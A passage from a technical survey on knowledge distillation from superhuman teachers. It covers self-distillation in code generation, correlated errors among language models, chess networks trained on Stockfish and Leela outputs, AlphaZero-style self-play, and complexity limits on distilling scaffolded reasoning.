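where μ is the model's overall bias, A the variance of its average error from one question to the next, and B the variance of its answers to the same question. More answers reduce only the last term. In the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

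These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and a superhuman teacher might have a different mix of errors. Still, a student that learned such a teacher's answers perfectly would also learn A.

Long answers leave more room for random errors, because one bad token can ruin an otherwise correct program. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model with 30 billion parameters write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the same model on these solutions without checking whether any worked. On a test of new problems, its success rate rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its success rate above 43.5%.

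Zhang, Bai and colleagues' explanation is that code has some places where only one token works and others where several approaches are reasonable. A low temperature prevents mistakes in the first but also stops the model from exploring in the second. They excluded unlikely tokens while generating the training data. Training on that data taught the model to favor one token where only one works and to keep several options open elsewhere, which no single temperature can do. The teacher and student were the same network, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger teacher. However, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) finds that training a model on its own unfiltered outputs can make it worse, and that having the model check them first helps.

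A student might also remove errors that the teacher repeats every time, if those errors follow no pattern. A chess engine might always rate one position slightly too high and a similar position slightly too low. A student too simple to memorise both errors would learn something in between, which could be closer to the truth. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that this can happen in linear regression, where the student fits a weighted sum to the teacher's answers. The teacher and student learn the strong patterns equally well. In the weak patterns, noise adds ½ to the teacher's error and 2δ² to the student's, where δ is close to zero if training stops early. The student is more accurate than the teacher if δ is below one half and the student's other errors are small. This result applies to a simple kind of model, and the limits that keep a student from learning noise could also keep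 it from learning fine distinctions on which a superhuman teacher's play depends.

The remaining mechanisms help less. A single teacher already has all the knowledge in its corpus, so interpolation helps only where the teacher failed to combine two pieces of it. Better priors could help if the corpus records something the teacher didn't control. For example, a student trained to predict the results of an engine's games might learn that the engine often loses from a kind of position it rates highly.

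### When the student has strengths of its own

A student that has already learned from other sources can combine its own strengths with the teacher's. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Teacher* using on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student writes. The tasks were simulated household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. A small student model began with a success rate of 16.5%, compared with 68.9% for its teacher. Its success rate rose to 82.8% during training, then fell to 73.7%. At their peaks, this student and another solved 57% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and more than 93% of those their teachers usually solved.

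Zhong and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of attempts. The student starts out making one correctly 99% of the time and the other only 10% of the time, so it succeeds in about 10%. Training corrects large weaknesses quickly, and in their example it erodes the student's strength much more slowly, so the student's success rate climbs to 82% before sinking towards the teacher's 69%. The imitation loss keeps falling even as the success rate declines, because it penalises every departure from the teacher, including the useful ones.

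Stopping at the peak requires someone to measure success, and the teacher didn't supply that information. The extra ability also came from the student's earlier training. A student that started from random weights and learned only from this teacher would have had no such strengths. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports much smaller leads for students whose teachers were built from the same network. On mathematics, for example, the student scored 36.2 and the teacher 35.3.

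### Combining several teachers

Several superhuman teachers could restore some of the variety that a single one lacks, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continued, superhuman teachers would make fewer errors, but those errors would be less likely to cancel out.

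Voting among such models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the models' own averages, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best model alone.

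On 98.4% of the legal questions, however, at least one model had the right answer, so a student that knew which teacher to follow would have done far better than the vote. Human writing provides some of this guidance, because people tend to write about what they know, whereas machines usually answer whatever they are asked. If two teachers with different strengths answer every question, the student learns a blend of the two. Cunningham's model predicts that this blend will be worse in each subject than the teacher that knows the subject. Developers could avoid this by testing the teachers and giving each one the questions it answers best. A student of one chess engine and one theorem prover could then be better overall than either, without surpassing the engine at chess or the prover at mathematics.

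### How far past its teacher a student could get

Suppose a superhuman teacher solves 90% of a set of problems on average. It always solves 88% of them and always fails on 8%. On the other 4%, it succeeds in half its attempts and gives scattered wrong answers in the rest. A student that learned these probabilities exactly and always gave the teacher's most likely answer would solve 92%. But if the student also failed on 3% of the problems that the teacher always solves, it would solve about 89%, slightly fewer than the teacher.

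A student trained only on the outputs of one superhuman teacher should therefore outperform it slightly, if at all. Its lead should come mainly from problems on which the teacher's answers vary, and should mostly disappear when the teacher makes many attempts and gives its most common answer. A large lead over a teacher at its best setting would suggest that something else contributed, such as the student's earlier training or a search of its own.

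## Chess networks trained on the moves of superhuman engines

Chess is the clearest test of how much a student can learn from a superhuman teacher, because researchers can train a network from random weights on an engine's moves and then have it play hundreds of games against that engine.

A chess engine's strength comes from both its evaluation of positions and the search that uses those evaluations. Most of the experiments below train a network to predict the result of that search in one calculation, then make the network play without searching.

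### A student of Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a training dataset called ChessBench. They took 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023, extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million positions. They then had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor 24 years.

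Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted it into a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

This formula gives a player who is one pawn ahead a 59% chance of winning, and a player who is five pawns ahead an 86% chance. A forced checkmate counts as 100%. The range from 0% to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins, and the student is given a position and a move and predicts which bin Stockfish's evaluation falls into. This is much like training a language model, except that the student predicts only the last token, which has 128 possible values.

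The largest student was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters. To choose a move, a program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning. The program never tries the opponent's replies, so they can affect its choice only through the network's own calculation.

Memorising the corpus would not be enough to play well, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. About 15% of the positions in the test games also appeared in the training data, and most of these came from the first few moves. In another test, the student solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which began from a position in the training data.

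### How far the student fell short

In a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, the student had an Elo rating of 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, had 2711. That gap gives the student an expected score of about 8.5% against the teacher. Having to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones, weakened the teacher. When Stockfish could divide about the same total time freely among the moves, its rating was 2935, and the student's expected score against it was only 2.5%.

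Other programs in the tournament help to explain the gap. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method, both trained their networks through self-play, not on Stockfish's output. When Ruoss and colleagues switched off AlphaZero's search and let its network score each legal move, its rating fell from 2470 to 1992. Leela's fell from 2858 to 2418. These drops of 478 and 440 points are close to the student's deficit of 412. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their networks and in how much they search, but it suggests that the student fell short mainly because it couldn't search, and that a network trained another way would have had much the same problem.

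Larger students were stronger, with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, one with 136 million 2259, and the largest 2299. The largest had 16 layers, twice as many as the 136-million-parameter network, and the same width. Each layer performs one step of computation, so a deeper network can perform more steps before producing an output. Small networks with equal numbers of parameters solved 79.5% of the puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32.

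Giving Stockfish more time per evaluation made no clear difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained 9-million-parameter networks on evaluations that took Stockfish 50, 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds each. The networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles, respectively. Stockfish's strength no longer limited performance, at least for networks of this size.

The choice of positions mattered much more. A small student solved 83.3% of the puzzles when each distinct position was equally likely to come up in training, but only 49.9% when common openings came up as often as they do in real games. The 9-million-parameter student's rating against other programs on Lichess fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back row start in shuffled places. The pieces move the same way in both games, so much of what the student had learned must have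 depended on the kinds of position that arise from the normal start.

### Evaluations or bare moves

ChessBench also shows how much the type of output matters. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on the same million games with different labels. One learned Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, and another learned only its best move. When the networks played each other, the first was rated 492 Elo points higher, which implies that the second would score about 6% of the points in games between the two.

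The difference in the amount of training data caused about half of this gap. A million games yield 1.6 billion move evaluations but only 55 million best moves, because each position has many legal moves but only one best move. When both networks learned from 40 million examples, the gap shrank to 252 points, and the weaker network's expected score rose to 19%. A third network, which learned one evaluation per position, did about as well as the first when trained on the same amount of data.

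Ruoss and colleagues think the remaining gap exists because a bare move contains less information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. To find the best move, Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move, about 29 in an average position. Each bare-move label therefore took far more of the teacher's computation, but with equal numbers of examples, the network trained on these labels was still much weaker.

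They expected that most of the gap would close if the student learned a probability for every move instead of the best move alone. They did not test this, but Leela's training data contain such probabilities.

### Students of Leela's search

Leela counts how often its search visits each move, and a move's share of the visits serves as its probability. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on a fixed collection of these probabilities and the results of the games. The data came from an earlier Leela network of about 100 million parameters, which searched 600 positions before each move and played both sides of every game. The training data therefore contained no human games, whereas the positions in ChessBench came from games between people.

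The new student, Leela-CF, had a rating of 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. The rating scale is anchored to ChessBench's largest student, which is set at 2299. A player rated 2466 can expect to score 72% of the points against that student. Leela-CF also needed about 1/56 as much computation as the older student to play its most probable move.

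Some of the improvement came from a better design. Leela-CF treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position, so a bishop's square can be closely linked to the far end of its diagonal. In small networks, this way of representing the board added 83 points over a standard one. An earlier design from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) had already reached 2385 after training on 500 million of Leela's games.

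Monroe and colleagues did not rate the searching teacher on the same scale, but in the ChessBench tournament Leela was rated 2858 when searching with 400 simulations. A player rated 2466 would be expected to score about 9% against it. So a better network trained on richer records seems to trail a searching engine by about as much as Stockfish's student trailed Stockfish.

A network without search can still be right where a searching engine is wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a position that seemed lost, built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its own side as the equivalent of seven pawns ahead. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, assigned a 93% probability to the only move that saved the game and rated a draw as the most likely result. But the network had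 learned from Leela's games, not Stockfish's, and Leela found the defence in play, so the example shows that a student can learn from its teacher an understanding that another superhuman engine lacks.

### Copying a search and playing without one

The handicap of playing without search is clearest in positions with a forced checkmate. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested the publicly released version of Leela's network, which matches Leela-CF in its reported dimensions. Without search, it solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 98.8% of mate-in-two, 92.6% of mate-in-three, 77.2% of mate-in-four and 58.0% of mate-in-five.

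The network can even miss a mate in one, which a search of a single move would find. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a different check 35.8%.

In some of these mistakes, the network finds the right move internally but doesn't choose it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move each layer of an older Leela network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the network's final choice was a different and usually quieter move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own evaluation was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the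 network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's search, which supplies the training labels, would put almost all its weight on the winning move in these puzzles, so the training data was not at fault. Safe moves are better in most positions, and the network seems to have learned to prefer them too broadly.

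Miłosz and colleagues give two further reasons why copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one. First, the labels reflect how the search divides its visits, which suits a player who will search again on the next move. If a sacrifice wins only when five exact moves follow, it may be the right choice for the teacher but the wrong one for a student that will probably miss the fourth. Second, as is common with a fixed corpus, the student ends up in different positions from those in its training games, because those games came from a player that searched and a student without search makes different mistakes.

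To remove both mismatches, they trained the network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for good results and penalising it for abandoning moves it had originally considered promising. The best version gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. These results may overstate the method's benefit, since this was the best of many versions. However, the extra training lasted only about 2,000 weight updates, so a longer run might achieve more. The gain is far smaller than the roughly 400 points that separate such networks from engines that search.

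The further training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked close to the top. In 71% of the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. The training never turned a move into the first choice if the original network had given it a probability below 5%. The further training was also reinforcement learning, so even the 16.6 points don't count as a result of imitation.

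In another test, Miłosz and colleagues trained the original network on puzzle solutions instead. It then solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Success at puzzles is therefore a poor guide to playing strength. The ChessBench student solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but its rating was 171 points lower.

### Games against people

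Nobody has shown that a student without search plays better than the best humans. The main evidence is the 2895 rating that Ruoss and colleagues' largest student earned in 174 games of blitz, or fast chess, against people on Lichess. They call this grandmaster level, after the highest title in chess. Monroe and colleagues put the strongest human players at roughly 3000, although the figure depends on the pool of players. Against an opponent rated 3000 in the same pool, the student would be expected to score about 35% of the points.

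The same network rated only 2299 when most of its opponents were other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. People on Lichess seldom play against programs, so the two pools may be on different scales. People also tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, so the network has to finish the win. And programs are more likely to punish the network's occasional tactical blunders. Strong players who studied its games found that when it lost to a program, it was usually because of a single blunder in that game.

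Stockfish also helped the student finish won games. Every easily won position falls into the top bin, so the student's predictions don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and it may play aimless moves. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them. The student had already reached a winning position by then, but its rating of 2895 still reflects some of Stockfish's technique for finishing games.

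Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where people have time to calculate. According to their survey, the only reported games against people, apart from blitz on Lichess, are five exhibition games against a player rated 2100. Even a convincing win over an average grandmaster would not show that a network is superhuman, because the best players are much stronger.

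Leela-CF is stronger than the ChessBench student and may be closer to the top humans. But its 167-point lead comes from games between programs, so it can't simply be added to the student's rating of 2895.

### AlphaZero as repeated distillation

The networks discussed so far learned from finished engines. With AlphaZero's training method, a network learns from its own play instead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small system that uses this method. Its network starts from random weights and outputs a probability for every legal move and a prediction of whether the player will win, draw or lose.

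Before each move, the system searches. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of those visits that went on to this move. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected.

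Suppose a position has had 100 visits. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and its average value over 80 visits is 0.10. Move B had a probability of 0.1, and its average value over 4 visits is 0.15. The formula gives A 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 and B 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so the search visits B next. If B's average value stays high, B might have 500 of the visits after 800 in total, or 62.5%, although the network gave it a probability of only 10%.

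These shares become the training labels, so the network learns to give B something closer to 62.5%. It also learns to predict the result of the game. In each round, the network is the student, and its teacher is the same network combined with search. The student never fully catches up with the search it copies, but it does improve. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better games and labels.

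This loop can take a system far beyond its first teacher, a search guided by random weights. It goes beyond imitation by using the rules of chess, which determine the legal moves and checkmates in the search and the winner of each game. Without this information, the network could only keep copying its own outputs.

One of Braun's experiments shows why the search has to improve on the network's first guess. A program shortened the search wherever it predicted that more searching would change little. The labels stayed reasonably close to those of a deep search, but the resulting networks were 60 to 100 points weaker than networks trained on labels from a fixed amount of search. Braun's explanation is that many of the labels merely repeated what the network already predicted.

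A mistake in the training data can also get worse over successive rounds of training. An earlier version of the system searched the final stages of long games less deeply and left them out of the data. The network became bad at finishing games, so about 30% of them reached the length limit without a result. The system then had to estimate who would have won, and its poor estimates went into the next round of training.

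### Giving a distilled network its search back

Braun's final network has 6.3 million parameters. It trained for two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics processors, rented for $43. Braun measured its strength with different amounts of search, then trained a student with 470,000 parameters on positions and search results from the same kind of self-play. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 and are on a different scale from those in ChessBench.

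| Searches per move | Braun's network | Smaller student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | not measured |
| 100 | 2456 | not measured |
| 1,000 | 2925 | not measured |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 2697 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 2873 |

Running 100,000 searches per move added 1,593 Elo points to the larger network's rating without changing its weights. By the Elo formula, the network without search would score about one game point in 10,000 games against the version with search. The first 100 searches accounted for half of the improvement, and the last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000, added only 137 Elo points. Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take less than five seconds.

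The smaller student also became strong once it could search. With 100,000 searches per move, its rating was more than 1,200 points higher than that of its teacher's network without search. But it was still slightly weaker than the larger network with only 1,000 searches per move. Search can therefore make up for much of what a student failed to learn, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

It is unclear whether more search narrows or widens the gap between a student and its teacher. In an earlier experiment, Braun trained a 1.3-million-parameter student directly on a larger network's predictions. The student was 176 points weaker than that network when each made 25 searches per move, and 258 points weaker with 250. In the table, however, the gap shrinks from 417 points to 378, a change well within the margin of error. Monroe and colleagues found that search clearly reduced Leela-CF's lead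 over an older Leela network of about the same size. Leela-CF was about 280 to 300 points stronger without search, and 105 to 112 points stronger when both searched for the same amount of time in the full engine.

A lead of more than 100 points is large for a top engine. Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. With networks of the new design, Leela won three online Top Chess Engine Championship tournaments in which Stockfish also played, and beat Stockfish in the final of one.

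Leela-CF also surpassed the network that had generated its training data. It had almost twice as many parameters, and it was trained on the older network's output with search, which was much better than that network's play without search. This is effectively one more round of the AlphaZero loop, run on a fixed corpus. A student can surpass its teacher's network while remaining weaker than that network combined with search. If the student is also given search, it can surpass the combined system, and the result is clearly superhuman. Its training is still only imitation, but its play then also relies on the rules of chess and a great deal of extra computation.

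### Whether the student needed a superhuman teacher

Networks trained on engine moves are far stronger than the networks trained on weak human players, which reached about 1500. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests against other programs on Lichess, their largest engine-trained network was rated 2299, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from OpenAI, was rated 1755. But these models also differ in size, design and amount of chess data, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning from an engine. A fair test would train identical networks on the same positions, one with Stockfish's choices and the other with those of the best human players. Ruoss and colleagues did not run this test.

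In the ChessBench tournament, networks that learned from the superhuman engine Stockfish had no clear advantage over networks trained by self-play, which learned from their own search. Leela's self-play network rated 2418 without search, higher than the Stockfish-trained network. AlphaZero's network rated 1992, slightly below the smallest Stockfish-trained network, although it had three times as many parameters.

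Learning from a finished teacher saves computation. Monroe and colleagues note that generating the games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, since each position usually requires hundreds of evaluations by the network. Their student avoided this step by learning from games that Leela had already played. In chess, then, imitation is mainly a shortcut to a level that self-play can also reach. The shortcut would matter more in a field where no rule decides who has won, because a network there could not so easily learn through self-play.

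## Limits set by the student's size and number of steps

A chess network that plays without search has to choose its move in one pass through its layers. A language model likewise produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. If a superhuman teacher reached its answer through thousands of steps, each depending on the last, the student has to find a shortcut or take the steps itself. Which it can do depends on the size of its network and how much it writes before answering.

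### Steps within a token and between tokens

A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, but its layers run one after another, so a 16-layer network can perform at most 16 sequential rounds of computation before it writes a token. Making the network wider increases the computation in each round without adding rounds. Writing more tokens does add rounds, because each new token joins the input and the next pass can build on it. A 16-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 16,000 sequential rounds.

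*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) illustrates this with a task that amounts to tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. A network that answers at once has a fixed number of rounds to combine all the rearrangements, but the number it needs grows with the length of the list, even if it combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. If it writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, each token takes little work. In the paper's experiments, only the networks that wrote these intermediate results did the task well. The paper also proves that T written steps are enough for a transformer to simulate a logic circuit with T gates.

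Theorists describe these limits with classes of circuits, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys. A circuit passes a string of zeros and ones through layers of simple gates and outputs yes or no. The class AC0 contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. No AC0 circuit can compute a majority, so TC0 is the larger class. It includes multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list.

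Transformers need majority gates because their layers take averages over many tokens. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and answers at once, it can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that this holds even if the network gets much wider as the input gets longer. Written reasoning can lift the limit if there is enough of it. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, some of which assume an idealised form of attention, come to this for an input of length n:

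| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| A multiple of log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| A multiple of n | All that take time proportional to n, and none that need more than about n² |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the class P: all that take time up to some fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | All that any computer can solve |

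Voting over many short chains of thought doesn't always make up for their length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a graph connectivity task that one long chain can solve but a majority vote over many short ones can't, assuming a standard conjecture in circuit complexity.

These results concern what a network could compute with the right weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that training may not find those weights. The upper limits apply to every student, whatever its training data, because no choice of weights would let it exceed them.

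### Students of a model with a scaffold

Like chess engines, many strong language systems call a network many times. The program that does this, called a scaffold, stores the model's answers and selects the next query. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a student can learn to work without the scaffold. Their teacher was a small model inside a scaffold, and the student was a network of the same size trained on written records of the teacher's work.

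Gai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and 680,000 parameters on correct solutions to two tasks. In the first, the model had to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, closing every bracket with its partner in the right order. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a grid of 25 squares with up to three walls. They tested the model on problems like those in its training data and on shifted ones, in which the rare bracket types became common or the puzzles tended to need more moves.

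One scaffold let the model backtrack. After each step the model proposed, the program estimated the chance that the model would still finish correctly. If this chance was V before the step and V′ after it, the program took the step back with probability

1 − V′/V

or with a small minimum probability if that was larger. A step that cut the chance from 80% to 20% therefore had a 75% chance of reversal. The other scaffold, for Sokoban only, used a search method called A\*. It kept a list of positions and always continued from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far plus the box's distance from the target. From there it considered only the two moves to which the model gave the highest probabilities.

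The A\* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones. The backtracking teacher scored 76.5% and 60.5% in the comparable test. At test time, the student had to write the whole search record by itself, including dead ends. Students that started from random weights and trained on the records did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Students that started from the original model's weights finished at about its level, well below the teacher.

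Changing the data made little difference. Gai and colleagues gave the student 20 times as many records, trained it more than twice as long, and tried four record formats and several random seeds. Mixing ordinary solutions into the backtracking records repaired the damage from training on records alone, but raising their share above about 30% added almost nothing. Records from shifted puzzles slightly raised the student's score on such puzzles but left it about as far behind the teacher as before.

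As student size increased from 100,000 to 11.5 million parameters, the gap to the A\* teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13, though no student closed it. The largest students of the backtracking teacher outperformed their teacher on both familiar and shifted puzzles. But Gai and colleagues took the best run at each size, regardless of its share of ordinary solutions, and a larger network may be better at solving puzzles directly, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's search these students learned.

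A simpler scaffold was easier to learn from. It deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker reported a mistake, and the model wrote them again. With a perfect checker, the teacher, which was the model combined with this scaffold, completed 99.6% of the familiar strings and 87.3% of the shifted ones. A student of the same size, trained on the best mix of records, completed 97.0% and 67.7%. The original model completed 65.0% of the shifted strings, so little of what the student learned carried over to them.

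The design probably exaggerates some of these gaps. In one version of the backtracking scaffold, the program estimated the chance of success by letting the model finish the problem and checking the result. It did this once per step when producing the training records, but 1,000 times per step when Gai and colleagues measured the teacher. The student therefore learned from a much less reliable teacher than the one it was compared with. The backtracking teachers could also consult a checker during the test, unlike their students.

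### Finding a path through a graph

Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds compute things that no student of fixed depth can. Their example uses a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with one-way links between some of them. The problem is to decide whether any route leads from a given start node to a given target node. This problem can represent many kinds of search if the nodes are stages of an argument and the links are valid steps.

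Checking a single link takes one look-up in a table, which an AC0 circuit can do. The scaffold uses these look-ups to run a breadth-first search. It marks the start node, queries the model to find which unmarked nodes have a link from the newly marked ones, marks those, and repeats until it finds no more. A route to the target exists if the target is marked at the end. For N nodes, this takes at most N² queries and a few bits of memory per node.

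The student gets the whole table of links and has to answer after little or no reasoning. The difficulty of this problem is known quite precisely. It belongs to a class called NL, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. To check whether a route exists among a million nodes, such a computer stores its current node, which takes 20 bits, and a step count of about the same size. It repeatedly guesses the next node and checks the link. The answer is yes if some series of guesses reaches the target. Path-finding is also among the hardest problems in NL, because every other problem in the class can be rewritten as a path-finding problem, with the guessing computer's possible states as nodes and its possible moves as links.

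According to the theorem, if TC0 doesn't contain all of NL, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve path-finding on every graph, even if it first writes a chain of thought whose length is a fixed multiple of log n.

The proof supposes that such a student exists. Its chains of thought are so short that the number of possible chains grows only as a fixed power of n. With two possible symbols and an input of a million bits, a chain of 20 symbols has about a million possible forms. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and answer yes if a valid chain ends in yes. This adds only two layers, so the student's computation, including its reasoning, fits into TC0. Path-finding would then be in TC0. Since an AC0 circuit can rewrite any NL problem as path-finding, all of NL would be in TC0 too, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. The argument does not work for long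 reasoning, because a chain of 1,000 symbols has 2^1000 possible forms.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 does not contain NL, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that TC0 is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a different separation, VP ≠ VNP, that November. That separation concerns circuits that add and multiply, and doesn't settle whether TC0 contains NL.

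The theorem rules out a student that is right on every graph, but a student could still be right on nearly all the graphs that come up in practice. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer can solve path-finding if its number of layers grows as the logarithm of the input's length. Each round of computation can double the length of the routes covered, so ten rounds are enough for routes of 1,000 links. So a network of ordinary depth could in principle handle a graph of that size, although it would have to keep track of a million pairs of nodes.

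The theorem also doesn't apply to a student that reasons at length, since a transformer that writes enough can carry out a breadth-first search step by step. The Sokoban students wrote out whole searches, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. The most likely explanation is that a tiny network makes mistakes in the bookkeeping, which a scaffold does perfectly, and one mistake can spoil the rest of the search.

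### Longer reasoning and competition mathematics

An arithmetic experiment by Gai and colleagues shows that long reasoning can close the gap. The task was to evaluate expressions modulo 11, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 11. For example, (7 + 9) × 3 − 4 becomes 5 × 3 − 4, then 4 − 4, then 0. The expressions had 20 operations, and the researchers trained three-layer transformers to write some number of the 20 steps before giving the answer. The scaffold sampled 16 versions of each next step from the model, and a perfect checker accepted a correct one or sent the model back.

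With the scaffold, accuracy was high however many steps the model had learned to write. Without it, models that wrote few steps did far worse. Accuracy without the scaffold jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 on it matched accuracy with the scaffold. A model that writes 19 steps has only one operation left to perform when it gives the answer. The model could apparently perform one operation between written steps but not reliably two, so leaving out a tenth of the working was enough to make it less accurate without the scaffold than with it.

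Gai and colleagues then tested Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode switched off. On its own, it solved about 31% of 500 test problems. The teacher was the same model with a scaffold. It wrote 64 independent solutions, then read them in groups of four and wrote a new solution from each group, repeating this until one remained after three rounds. This took 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls and raised accuracy to 43.6%. The student, which also started as the same model, was trained on transcripts of successful runs and then had to produce a whole transcript in one call. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%, so it kept about two-fifths of the teacher's gain.

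When the teacher made only a few calls, the student recovered most of the gain. As the number of calls grew, the teacher kept improving but the student didn't. The usual fine-tuning method adjusts only a small set of added weights. Enlarging that set raised the student's score by 2.2 percentage points, but even training all of its weights left it well below the teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. But a model of that size is generally better at mathematics even before distillation, so its success doesn't prove it absorbed the scaffold's method.

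Some searches are too long for a student to read. Gai and colleagues put the same kind of scaffold around QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialising in olympiad proofs. The scaffold brought no clear improvement with five to seven calls but did with 40, when the full transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can take in at once. A superhuman system that searches for days would leave a far longer record, which its developers would have to shorten or split before a student could learn from it.

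### The capacity gap

Small students can have trouble even with records that fit. The capacity gap is the finding that a much stronger teacher can be a worse teacher for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, studied it with ten students, all of which had already learned from human text and practised following instructions. The training data were solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 in competition mathematics. In one comparison, the solutions came from a model that writes long reasoning traces, with second thoughts and changes of approach, or from a model of the same size that writes short ones. In the other, they came from a teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion. These are the average scores of the six students from the Qwen family on five mathematics tests, in percent:

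| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
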